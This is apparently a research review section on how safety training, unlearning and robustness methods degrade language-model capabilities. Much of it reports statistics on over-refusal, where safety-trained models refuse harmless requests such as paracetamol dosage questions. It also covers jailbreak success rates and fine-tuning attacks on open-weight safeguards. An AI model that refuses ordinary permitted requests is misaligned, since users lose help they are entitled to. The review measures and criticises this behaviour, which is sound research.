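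More attempts give a more precise score on the same 30 questions, but another year's contest may give a different result, as the gap between Jia and colleagues' AIME24 and AIME25 losses shows. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* also found large differences in performance between contest years. Combining contests makes the score more precise and less dependent on one year's questions. For the two unchanged models, the average over three years of AIME and another contest, HMMT, varied by 1.3 points between seeds, while the score on a single contest varied by as much as 6.7.

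## Which losses do tests of knowledge and reasoning miss?

Even a precise reasoning score can leave out much of what a user would notice. The model may have started to refuse harmless questions, ignore a requested format or make mistakes in Swahili. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) presents a set of tests for such changes. It defines forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model less useful, even if the model has lost no knowledge.

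### Three groups of abilities

CapTrack sorts abilities into three groups. The CAN group covers what a model can do with the best possible prompt. Besides knowledge and reasoning, this includes using a supplied text correctly and handling reworded questions and other languages.

The WILL group covers what the model does by default: whether it answers, how much of the relevant information it gives, and how long its answers are. The HOW group covers how reliably the model follows instructions. Its tests check, for example, whether the model produces valid JSON (a strict data format that programs can read), calls the right software tool, keeps to a rule from earlier in the conversation, and finds facts in a long document.

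Of 13 earlier studies that Thede and colleagues compared, nine tested factual knowledge, three tested reasoning and two tested willingness to answer. None tested tool use or the handling of long documents. Thede and colleagues chose the categories themselves, so we should expect some gaps. But most of the safety papers compared earlier in this report also rely on a knowledge test.

### Changes after legal and medical training

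Thede and colleagues further trained seven chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material mixed with general examples. They used instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. They then compared each model with its original version on 14,541 questions from 28 benchmarks.

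After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, the instruction-following test, but its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a 16.4% fall from a score of 80 would be about 13 points. A retention test made up of only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have shown a slight improvement.

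With matched data and settings, instruction fine-tuning caused an average loss of about 12.7%, compared with under 3% for DPO. The table shows the average relative change for each family after instruction fine-tuning on legal material.

| Ability | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3 | −11.3 | Stable |
| Key points covered in an answer | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
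| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

The Llama models' multilingual scores fell by 29.4%, although knowledge tests alone would have suggested only slight damage. Gemma's multilingual scores hardly changed. Larger models did not consistently lose less than small ones.

CapTrack's results are also evidence against using one broad test in place of the others after further training. Thede and colleagues correlated the changes in each pair of abilities across their models and training methods. Two thirds of the pairs had a correlation weaker than 0.3, and the median strength was 0.21, so the change in one ability was usually a poor predictor of the change in another.

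Not every change in the table is damage. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points. One of the largest falls, 54.9% for Gemma, was in how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing when Thede and colleagues cut off the end of a long prompt, including the question. They acknowledge that refusing more often here may reflect a more cautious default.

The study also concerns training for a profession rather than safety training, so it shows what standard tests can miss but not what a safety intervention does. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal material with general instruction data, the losses differed in detail but were no smaller overall, so the legal content was probably not the main cause. Safety fine-tuning might therefore have similar side effects. But they might be much milder, because safety fine-tuning can use far less data. The DirectRefusal experiments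 used 1,000 examples, compared with 60,000 in CapTrack's instruction fine-tuning.

### Three benchmarks for over-refusal

Over-refusal is the best-studied of the losses that knowledge tests miss. A medical student has a good reason to ask how much paracetamol is fatal, but the question resembles one from someone who intends harm. Benchmarks for over-refusal consist of such questions and differ mainly in how their developers found the questions.

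*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and others put violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, written by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. Without these, a model that obeyed every request would get a perfect score. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

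Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three more models voted on whether each result was safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the resulting 80,000 prompts are still harmful. They also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, so refusal rates on this set are higher than they would be on typical prompts.

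Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). This suggests a trade-off, but the correlation is across different models, so it does not show what happens to a single model when its developer makes it safer.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used two models to write prompts adversarially. The first was given people, places, objects and concepts extracted from harmful prompts, and used them to write a harmless prompt that looked dangerous. The second criticised the prompt, and the first revised it. The prompt was kept only if at least one of a pool of models refused it and another model judged it harmless. Human annotators then checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set, which covers 44 categories.

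FalseReject also has a middle category for answers that help while holding back anything risky, and counting these answers changes some results a lot. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the prompts, but 99.7% of its answers were at least partly helpful. For Microsoft's Phi-4 models, the gap between these two rates was 30 to 40 points. General ability was a poor guide to over-refusal. A Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 78.4% of the prompts, while one with 405 billion complied with 56.3%.

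### Over-refusal before and after safety training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest before-and-after results in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They applied several safety methods to the same models and measured jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and general ability. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B. The over-refusal figure is the average rate across FalseReject, OR-Bench's hard prompts and PHTest, a similar benchmark.

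| Version of Mistral-7B | Successful attacks (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1 | 13.5 | 59.1 | 42.6 |
| DPO | 16.9 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 42.9 |
| TA (task arithmetic) | 13.0 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| NPO | 5.3 | 68.3 | 58.7 | 39.4 |
| RB (circuit breaking with extra constraints) | 4.0 | 81.1 | 59.0 | 41.6 |
| CB (circuit breaking) | 9.3 | 37.5 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
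| Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method | 12.2 | 21.0 | 58.6 | 42.8 |

RB cut successful attacks from 46.1% to 4.0% and left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model went from refusing about one in seven of these harmless prompts to refusing 81% of them. No method lowered MMLU by as much as one point. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so a user with ordinary questions would be refused far less often. The comparison between versions is still fair, because every version received the same prompts.

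MMLU could hardly have detected the change in refusals, because its standard procedure always takes one of four letters as the answer, so the model has no opportunity to refuse. GSM8K lets the model write freely, but its grade-school math problems give the model no reason to refuse.

Reasoning tests can miss over-refusal as well. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the STAR-1 safety data barely changed its reasoning scores. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured over-refusal on XSTest for the same model and data, and it rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. With SafePath, another safety method for reasoning models, it rose to 41.2%. The two papers may have used different training settings, but a developer who saw only the reasoning scores could easily have concluded that STAR-1 did the model almost no harm.

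These results also show that an easy benchmark can be useful. Cui and colleagues criticise XSTest because recent models answer nearly all its safe prompts. That makes it poor at ranking good models, but it can still show an increase in refusals, because a refusal rate near zero has plenty of room to rise.

Safety training does not always increase over-refusal. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning lowered the average rate for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 12.9% to 11.6% on two benchmarks. The fall on XSTest amounted to three prompts out of 250, so it is better read as no change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method reduced over-refusal in Llama3-8B from 40.3% to 25.4%, while successful attacks fell from 13.7% to 8.6%. Their method gives less weight to harmful training examples that resemble harmless ones. It used prompts from OR-Bench to measure this resemblance, which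 may have helped on that benchmark, but over-refusal also fell on FalseReject. On PHTest, over-refusal rose by one point.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed under 5% of a model's weights to make it refuse one category of request. When the category was crime, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 42.2% to 83.6% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.2% to 2.6% on harmless ones. Across six models and five categories, the changed models refused between 0.6% and 12.8% of harmless prompts. A common alternative, which pushes the model's activations towards refusal while it runs, led to refusals of 22% to 68% of harmless prompts.

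Unusually, Kasliwal and colleagues also limited over-refusal when they chose the strength of the edit, to under 10% for most categories and under 15% for health and legal questions. The low rates are less surprising given that they rejected stronger edits that exceeded these limits.

The measured loss also depends on the starting model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) found only marginal differences in over-refusal between safety methods on models that already had strong safety training, such as Qwen3. A developer who tests a method only on such a model may miss most of the over-refusal it would cause in other models.

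### How refusal spreads to harmless questions

A model can learn to refuse too much even when every example in its training data is labelled correctly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how likely a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was to refuse three prompts during safety training: one harmful, one that only seemed harmful, and one ordinary. The model began to refuse too much early in training.

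The paper explains this with ‖K(x′, x)‖, which measures how strongly a training step on prompt x affects the model's response to prompt x′. Harmful prompts are similar to one another, so learning to refuse some of them teaches the model to refuse the rest. Harmless prompts that look harmful are also similar to harmful ones, and this similarity stayed high throughout training, so the same steps made the model more likely to refuse both. Dolgova and Stich likewise link the damage from unlearning to overlap.

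Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of three models. The classifiers did this well, but they tended to classify harmless prompts from OR-Bench as harmful. This explains why refusals spread to harmless prompts, but not why some training methods avoid most of the problem. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies do little to explain why correct labels fail to prevent over-refusal.

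### "Cannot" and "will not"

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal is a lost ability. Röttger and colleagues note that "cannot" in a model's refusal means "will not". Thede and colleagues distinguish refusal from lost ability for the same reason. They found that models whose default behaviour had changed a lot often still performed well when prompted appropriately, and they treat such changes as trade-offs whose value depends on the use. On this view, a safety intervention that makes a model refuse questions about paracetamol leaves the model's knowledge of pharmacology intact.

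Experiments that reverse over-refusal support this view. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples of helpful answers to alarming but harmless questions. The model trained with the extra examples gave at least partly helpful answers to 98.8% of the FalseReject test questions, compared with 57.4% for the model trained without them, and scored 54.0% on MMLU, compared with 52.2%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model the subject matter of 44 categories, which means it must mostly have had the knowledge already. The training questions came from the same process as the test questions, which inflates the result, but the share of at least partly helpful answers also rose from 44.6% to 64.7% on OR-Bench's hard prompts.

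The case for counting refusals as losses rests on what users receive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call over-refusal a severe loss of reliability, and warn that frustrated users may turn against the very values that the safety training was meant to protect. A simple formula makes the point about cost:

share of questions answered well = a × q

The share of harmless questions that the model tries to answer is a, and the share of those attempts that are good is q. Suppose a is 98% and q is 80%, so a student gets a good answer 78% of the time. If safety training makes the model refuse more and a falls to 60%, the student's rate of good answers falls to 48%. If unlearning instead damages the model's knowledge and q falls to 49%, the rate also falls to 48%.

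Whether a model is refusing or has lost knowledge matters more to the developer than to users, because a few examples or a new system prompt may undo a refusal, while lost knowledge needs retraining. If a model refuses too much, the developer may be right to claim that its knowledge survived, but not that users can still do what they did before.

Common tests measure only one part of the formula. MMLU allows no refusals, so it measures *q* with *a* fixed at 100%. XSTest measures *a* alone, because Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt as compliance, however inaccurate. A model that answered every sensitive question badly could pass XSTest, and it could pass MMLU too if MMLU has few questions on those subjects. Grading the quality of answers to harmless prompts, as Ko and colleagues did in their search for knowledge holes, would measure both parts together.

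Automatic judges can also confuse inability with unwillingness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same replies for harmfulness and for compliance. Models complied more often than they produced harm, so some harmless replies were not refusals. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training. The researchers suspect that small models write less coherent replies, which are harder for judges to classify.

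Developers may not agree on which refusals are mistakes. The categories that Kasliwal and colleagues train models to refuse include unqualified medical advice. A company that runs a general chatbot might count these refusals as successes, while a company that tutors medical students would count many of them as damage.

### Languages, calibration, variety, long context and tool use

For most abilities outside knowledge and reasoning, the studies above do not compare models before and after a safety intervention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, GSM8K and four other English-language benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used only MMLU and GSM8K. Kasliwal and colleagues added IFEval, a test of instruction following, on which Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 73.9% to 73.0% after the edit for crime. That result is reassuring, but it covers only one narrow kind of edit.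 Safety training could still affect the abilities that these studies did not compare.

CapTrack's results suggest looking first at other languages, because multilingual scores fell further than almost any other measure of what the models could do. CapTrack tests multilingual ability with 500 school arithmetic problems in ten languages and 500 reading questions in six. Even DPO, the gentler method, lowered these scores by about 9%.

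Long-context performance fell much less, with only minor losses for Gemma. Tool use was also mostly stable, although the Llama models lost 7.2% after instruction fine-tuning. The losses were mostly in tasks that need several tool calls, so a test with only single calls would have missed most of them.

Safety papers sometimes use long texts and tools to test whether a model is safe, rather than whether it has kept its abilities. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests whether models refuse harmful aims that they have to piece together from scattered fragments. *STAR-S* includes a safety test for models that use tools. A model that had become worse at using tools might look safer on such a test because it would complete fewer harmful tasks, so detecting the loss requires a test with harmless tasks.

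CapTrack reveals little about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. CapTrack counts how often a model uses cautious wording, but a model can hedge more without getting better at recognising its mistakes. To detect a change in calibration, an evaluator would have to record the model's confidence in each answer before and after the intervention and compare it with whether the answer was correct.

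Measuring variety properly requires several answers to the same prompt, but Thede and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next word every time, so each model gives only one. They did find that instruction fine-tuning made answers more uniform in length. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on fixed refusal texts kept repeating phrases such as "I should not answer this question" on XSTest. This shows a loss of variety in refusals, but not whether the same models would also write more repetitive stories or suggest fewer ideas.

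## How do robustness papers measure what their methods cost?

Before chat models existed, papers on robustness training already reported what their methods made worse as well as what they improved. The practice comes from research on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. These papers measure any loss in clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that a classifier labels correctly, and the gain in robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them.

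### The trade-off in image classifiers

Adversarial training includes altered images in the training data, so that the classifier learns to label them correctly too. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy this loses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows accuracy without and with adversarial training, for three limits on how far an attacker may change each pixel value.

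| Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20 → 89.64 | 0.99 → 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 92.20 → 86.54 | 0.08 → 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 92.20 → 79.57 | 0.00 → 41.93 |

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this cost may be unavoidable. In their theoretical example, each item has one strong feature that matches the correct label with probability p, and many weak features that are each only slightly informative. A classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker can shift each of them a little and reverse the average. They prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ is limited as follows:

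robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one with 96% can have up to 76%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images differ from this example. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while a typical attacker may change each value by only 0.031. They prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, so they attribute the trade-off to current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, noting that models might rely on fragile features even where a perfect classifier exists. The two sides disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is permanent, but both accept that the robust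 training methods of the time caused one.

More recent papers often leave out the ordinary model, which makes the loss of accuracy hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with classifiers trained without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the robust models averaged 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gaps were 17.5 and 29.5 points. Comparing models of similar design better isolates the effect of the training, although about half of the matches across all the data sets are only approximate. The gap to the best ordinary model is closer to what a buyer gives up by choosing a robust one.

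The loss of clean accuracy can now be much smaller than in 2018. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports clean accuracy of 92.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common design. That is within a point of the 93.0% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary ResNet-18. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 43% to 45%, far below the 75% of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, but that model is much larger.

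### Uneven losses across classes

An average loss of clean accuracy can hide much larger losses in particular classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a classifier's accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class with and without adversarial training. The table shows the two hardest classes and the two easiest.

| Class | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Robust accuracy after training (%) |
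|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 → 65.2 | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 → 73.1 | 16.9 | 33.6 |
| Car | 98.2 → 93.9 | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 → 93.6 | 2.9 | 59.2 |

Average clean accuracy fell by roughly 8.5 points, but accuracy on cats fell by almost three times as much. Cats also gained the least protection. A shortage of cat pictures doesn't explain this pattern, because the classes have equal numbers of images. Hooker and colleagues found similarly uneven losses from pruning.

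Xu and colleagues ask whether the gap is just a result of lower overall accuracy. Their figures partly support this, because the error rate roughly tripled for both cats and cars, and cats had far more errors at the start. To show that lower accuracy is not the only cause, they analyse two classes of data, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. The most robust linear classifier moves the boundary towards the harder class, so the easier class has fewer errors than before and the harder class has more. But even the easiest classes got worse in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so this mechanism can be only part of the explanation.

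Their remedy adds a limit for every class i to the training objective:

error on class i − average error ≤ τ

This resembles a retention claim with a margin for each ability, but it compares each class with the new model's average instead of with the original model, so a classifier that became equally bad at every class would meet the limit. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that another method significantly reduced the differences between classes, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the results of such remedies as unsatisfactory.

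### Circuit breakers

Language models have no fixed set of classes, so robustness papers usually measure their cost with general benchmarks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced circuit breaking, which minimises a loss with two parts:

L = α × (1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α × (t/2T) × L_retain

L_harm measures how closely the model's activations on harmful text match the original model's in direction, and it reaches zero when the two directions are at right angles. L_retain is the distance between the two models' activations on harmless text. T is the total number of training steps and t is the current step, so L_retain has no weight at the start of training and the same weight as L_harm at the end.

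The table shows results before and after circuit breaking for two models. The last column shows R2D2, an earlier model adversarially trained to resist jailbreaks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Measure | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (%) | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 | 31.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 | 6.00 |
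| MMLU (%) | 59.1 → 58.9 | 65.6 → 65.0 | 61.3 |
| ARC (%) | 62.3 → 62.4 | 62.0 → 61.4 | 60.9 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 84.8 → 82.6 | 78.6 → 76.8 | 83.0 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 66.8 → 67.0 | 51.7 → 51.7 | 45.5 |
| WinoGrande (%) | 76.8 → 77.4 | 75.9 → 76.7 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K (%) | 42.9 → 44.1 | 78.6 → 78.5 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary requests refused (%) | 2.0 → 3.4 | 2.2 → 6.2 | 10.6 |

Zou and colleagues describe the capability loss as less than 1%. That is true of MT-Bench and the average of the other six benchmarks, but both models lost about two points on HellaSwag.

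The largest change was in refusals. Zou and colleagues sent each model 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For Llama, refusals rose from 11 requests to 31, or about one in 16. The rise for Mistral, from 10 to 17, could be due to chance. Zou and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, and for the circuit-broken models they also used perplexity, presumably to catch replies that had turned into nonsense. The perplexity check makes sense, but using it only on the circuit-broken models may slightly exaggerate the increase.

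"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" reports that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests. That puts the circuit-broken Llama's rate in context, but the increase caused by circuit breaking has to be measured against the original Llama. The paper gives no refusal rate for Cygnet, its most robust model, which combines circuit breakers with other methods and scored higher than the original Llama on the benchmarks.

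Zhang, Chen and colleagues later tested harder prompts and found a larger side effect. In their experiments, circuit breaking nearly tripled Mistral-7B's refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Zou and colleagues could not have used XSTest as an independent check on such refusals, because they had put its prompts in the retain set.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tests tool use, which few safety papers do. A version of Llama with circuit breakers for harmful tool calls scored 76.0 on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 74.8 without them. Its retain set included harmless function calls, so we can't tell from this result whether tool use would survive if they were left out.

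R2D2 scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU but refused five times as many ordinary requests. Its training may not explain the whole difference, since R2D2 was built from a Zephyr model, not Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### Tamper-resistant safeguards

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further and may restore knowledge that its developer removed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, TAR, to prevent this. TAR first suppresses the knowledge, then simulates attempts to restore it and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. A retain loss is meant to protect everything else.

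The method reduced the model's other abilities much more than ordinary unlearning did. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the removed knowledge, before any further fine-tuning.

| Knowledge removed | Original (%) | RMU (%) | TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

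The average loss from TAR was 10.6 points. For biosecurity, the loss was 12.6 points, of which the initial suppression caused 7.6 and the tamper-resistance training 5.0. Part of the loss came from the weight chosen for tamper resistance. With a lower weight, the model kept 62.5% accuracy instead of 54.7%, but later fine-tuning restored more of the hazardous knowledge, bringing average accuracy on questions about it to 39.9% instead of 35.2%.

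Tamirisa and colleagues do not report whether their method damages adjacent knowledge because, like Doshi and Stickland, they left the related subjects out of the test. Those subjects were at risk, since the forget set for biosecurity included ordinary text on cell biology and a general collection of biology questions and answers. The retain set did contain other biology text, but students also ask about cell biology, for example how a virus enters a cell. An evaluator could separate intended from accidental losses by reporting the excluded subjects in their own column.

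A separate version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. The relevant loss is the full 1.8 points, because the developers started with a model that scored 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that harmless abilities were "largely preserved" because 6.3 is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open models.

TAR can also hinder legitimate fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the model may perform badly if the new training data contain material like the forget set. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics raised its accuracy on that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%. But a company building a tutor for medical students would want to train on biology, where the warning applies.

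In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) measured how eleven models changed during such fine-tuning, training them on biology data for 500 steps and testing them every 100. TAR's accuracy on general questions averaged only 14.4%, which they call a "severe capability collapse". Tamirisa and colleagues regard low accuracy after an attack as acceptable, since it is the attacker who ends up with the less accurate model. That is reasonable if everyone who trains the model on biology is an attacker, but the medical tutoring company would lose the same accuracy.

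### Testing the model in the format people use

Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A system prompt often comes first. If evaluators leave all of this out and give the model a benchmark question as plain text, they are testing the same weights but a different system from the one people use.

Let s(w, f) be the score of a model with weights w in prompt format f. If w₀ are the original weights and w₁ the new ones, the loss that users experience is:

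loss = s(w₀, deployed format) − s(w₁, deployed format)

A test on plain text estimates this loss only if the format affects the old and new models equally. That is doubtful after safety training, because if the examples of refusals always appear inside the template, the model may learn to refuse mainly when it sees the template's markers. A plain-text test could then show no loss while the deployed model refuses harmless requests.

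The same problem can arise during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) trains a model to resist small changes to its embeddings, which takes less compute than training on jailbreak prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that adversarial training of language models combines an adversarial loss with a utility loss, which is meant to preserve ordinary usefulness. If the utility examples and the retention test are both in plain text, the model could do well on both while getting worse inside the template.

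TamperTest's result for TAR shows why the answer format matters too. A model that had only lost its knowledge should score about 25% on four-choice questions, the same as guessing, but the TAR model averaged 14.4% on general questions and 8.3% on hazardous ones. Most likely it often failed to write a recognisable choice, which the standard MMLU procedure would have hidden.

A developer can check for such effects by running a few hundred harmless requests through both models, with the template, system prompt and output settings that users will get. Plain-text scores are still useful for comparing results with earlier papers and for locating a problem. If a loss appears only inside the template, the model probably still has the knowledge.

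### Scores that combine safety and capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed combine the two sides of the trade-off in one number. At each step of fine-tuning, they calculate:

score = safety × capability

The score is the product of safety and capability, averaged over the whole fine-tuning run. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The score uses a product rather than an ordinary average because a product falls sharply when either factor is close to zero, so a model that stays safe by becoming useless should score badly.

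TAR did come last, with 0.145. But a product can rise even when capability falls sharply. The table applies the formula to Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity results before any further fine-tuning, using MMLU accuracy as the measure of capability. The last row is hypothetical.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.295 | 0.673 | 0.20 |
| RMU | 0.688 | 0.658 | 0.45 |
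| TAR | 0.719 | 0.547 | 0.39 |
| Hypothetical | 0.547 | 0.719 | 0.39 |

TAR nearly doubled the product of safety and capability while losing 12.6 points of general accuracy. The hypothetical model has the same product but is more capable than the original. At TAR's level of safety, the product would not drop below the original model's until capability fell below 0.276, which is barely better than guessing.

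Measuring safety as the error rate on hazardous questions is also a problem, because a broken model gets those questions wrong too. A program that guessed at random would score about 0.75 on safety and about 0.25 on capability, for a product of 0.19. That is higher than TAR's 0.145 and about the same as the 0.194 of an intact Llama model with one billion parameters.

Small differences in the score mean little. Llama with circuit breakers scored 0.297, slightly worse than the 0.316 of a later release, Llama 3.1, without them. Changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per benchmark, and their five MMLU subjects did not include biology or medicine.

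They do publish safety and capability separately, so a reader can tell that TAR's low score came from a loss of capability. Combined scores can be useful for ranking, as long as their parts appear beside them. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports both the combined score and its parts for image classifiers. Training one method against a stronger attacker raised its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 50.91% but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. The harmonic mean of the two fell from 62.7 to 61.5, which correctly indicates a bad trade, but only the separate figures show that the drop came from clean accuracy.

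Bunzel does not combine a method's benefit and the loss it causes, arguing that the trade-off has two dimensions. Another option is to hold the loss fixed and compare the benefit. Zou and colleagues did this to compare circuit breakers with two classifiers that monitor the model's activations and stop harmful replies. They adjusted each classifier until it refused 6.2% of the WildChat requests, the same share as Llama with circuit breakers. At that rate, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against circuit breakers and 6.8% against the better classifier. A developer who has decided how many refusals of harmless requests users will accept can use this comparison directly, though the methods may still differ in other losses.

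## Which abilities should be kept when helpful and harmful uses share the same knowledge?

A developer can set an acceptable loss only for abilities that the model should keep, and researchers disagree about which those are. For example, when RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions to about chance, Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the method removes too much. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, include virology among the subjects to remove, so they would count the same drop as a success.

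They aimed to remove medical knowledge, which they defined to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology. They tested whether it was gone using the six MMLU subjects that the medical student from the earlier example would care about most.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, and biology for the harmless subject beside it, because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Even so, the two papers show that we can't tell from a score alone whether a lost ability counts as damage, because that depends on what someone has decided the model is for.

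In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues avoided choosing which of these abilities to keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of both of their MMLU averages because these subjects overlap with the WMDP questions on hazardous biology. The averages therefore miss any loss in virology, where their filter probably did some of its worst damage. They acknowledge that they adopted the WMDP questions as their target without trying to define the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge.

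### Testing the knowledge next to a filter

Most data filters keep or reject whole documents. If an article about indoor farming contains one sentence about salmonella, a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They trained a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of a token to judge whether it is medical, which helps with words like "virus" that are also used in computing. During pretraining, the model either reads a medical token without being trained to predict it or is given a placeholder instead.

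To compare the two kinds of filter, they trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical and biology articles, where a higher loss means the model predicts the text less well. Plotting one loss against the other gives a trade-off curve for each kind of filter. A stricter filter raises the medical loss, as intended, but tends to raise the biology loss too.

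For the same medical loss, token filtering had consistently lower biology loss than document filtering. This is probably because document filtering also discards harmless text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. A developer who uses token filtering still has to decide how much biology ability to give up for a further reduction in medical ability.

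In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. MMLU biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. The filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often. When asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

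The biology loss probably understates the damage. Before measuring it, Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the biology articles, using the labelling method that produced the filter's training data. If that method mistakes some biology for medicine, those tokens disappear from both the training data and the test. The MMLU biology questions do not have this problem.

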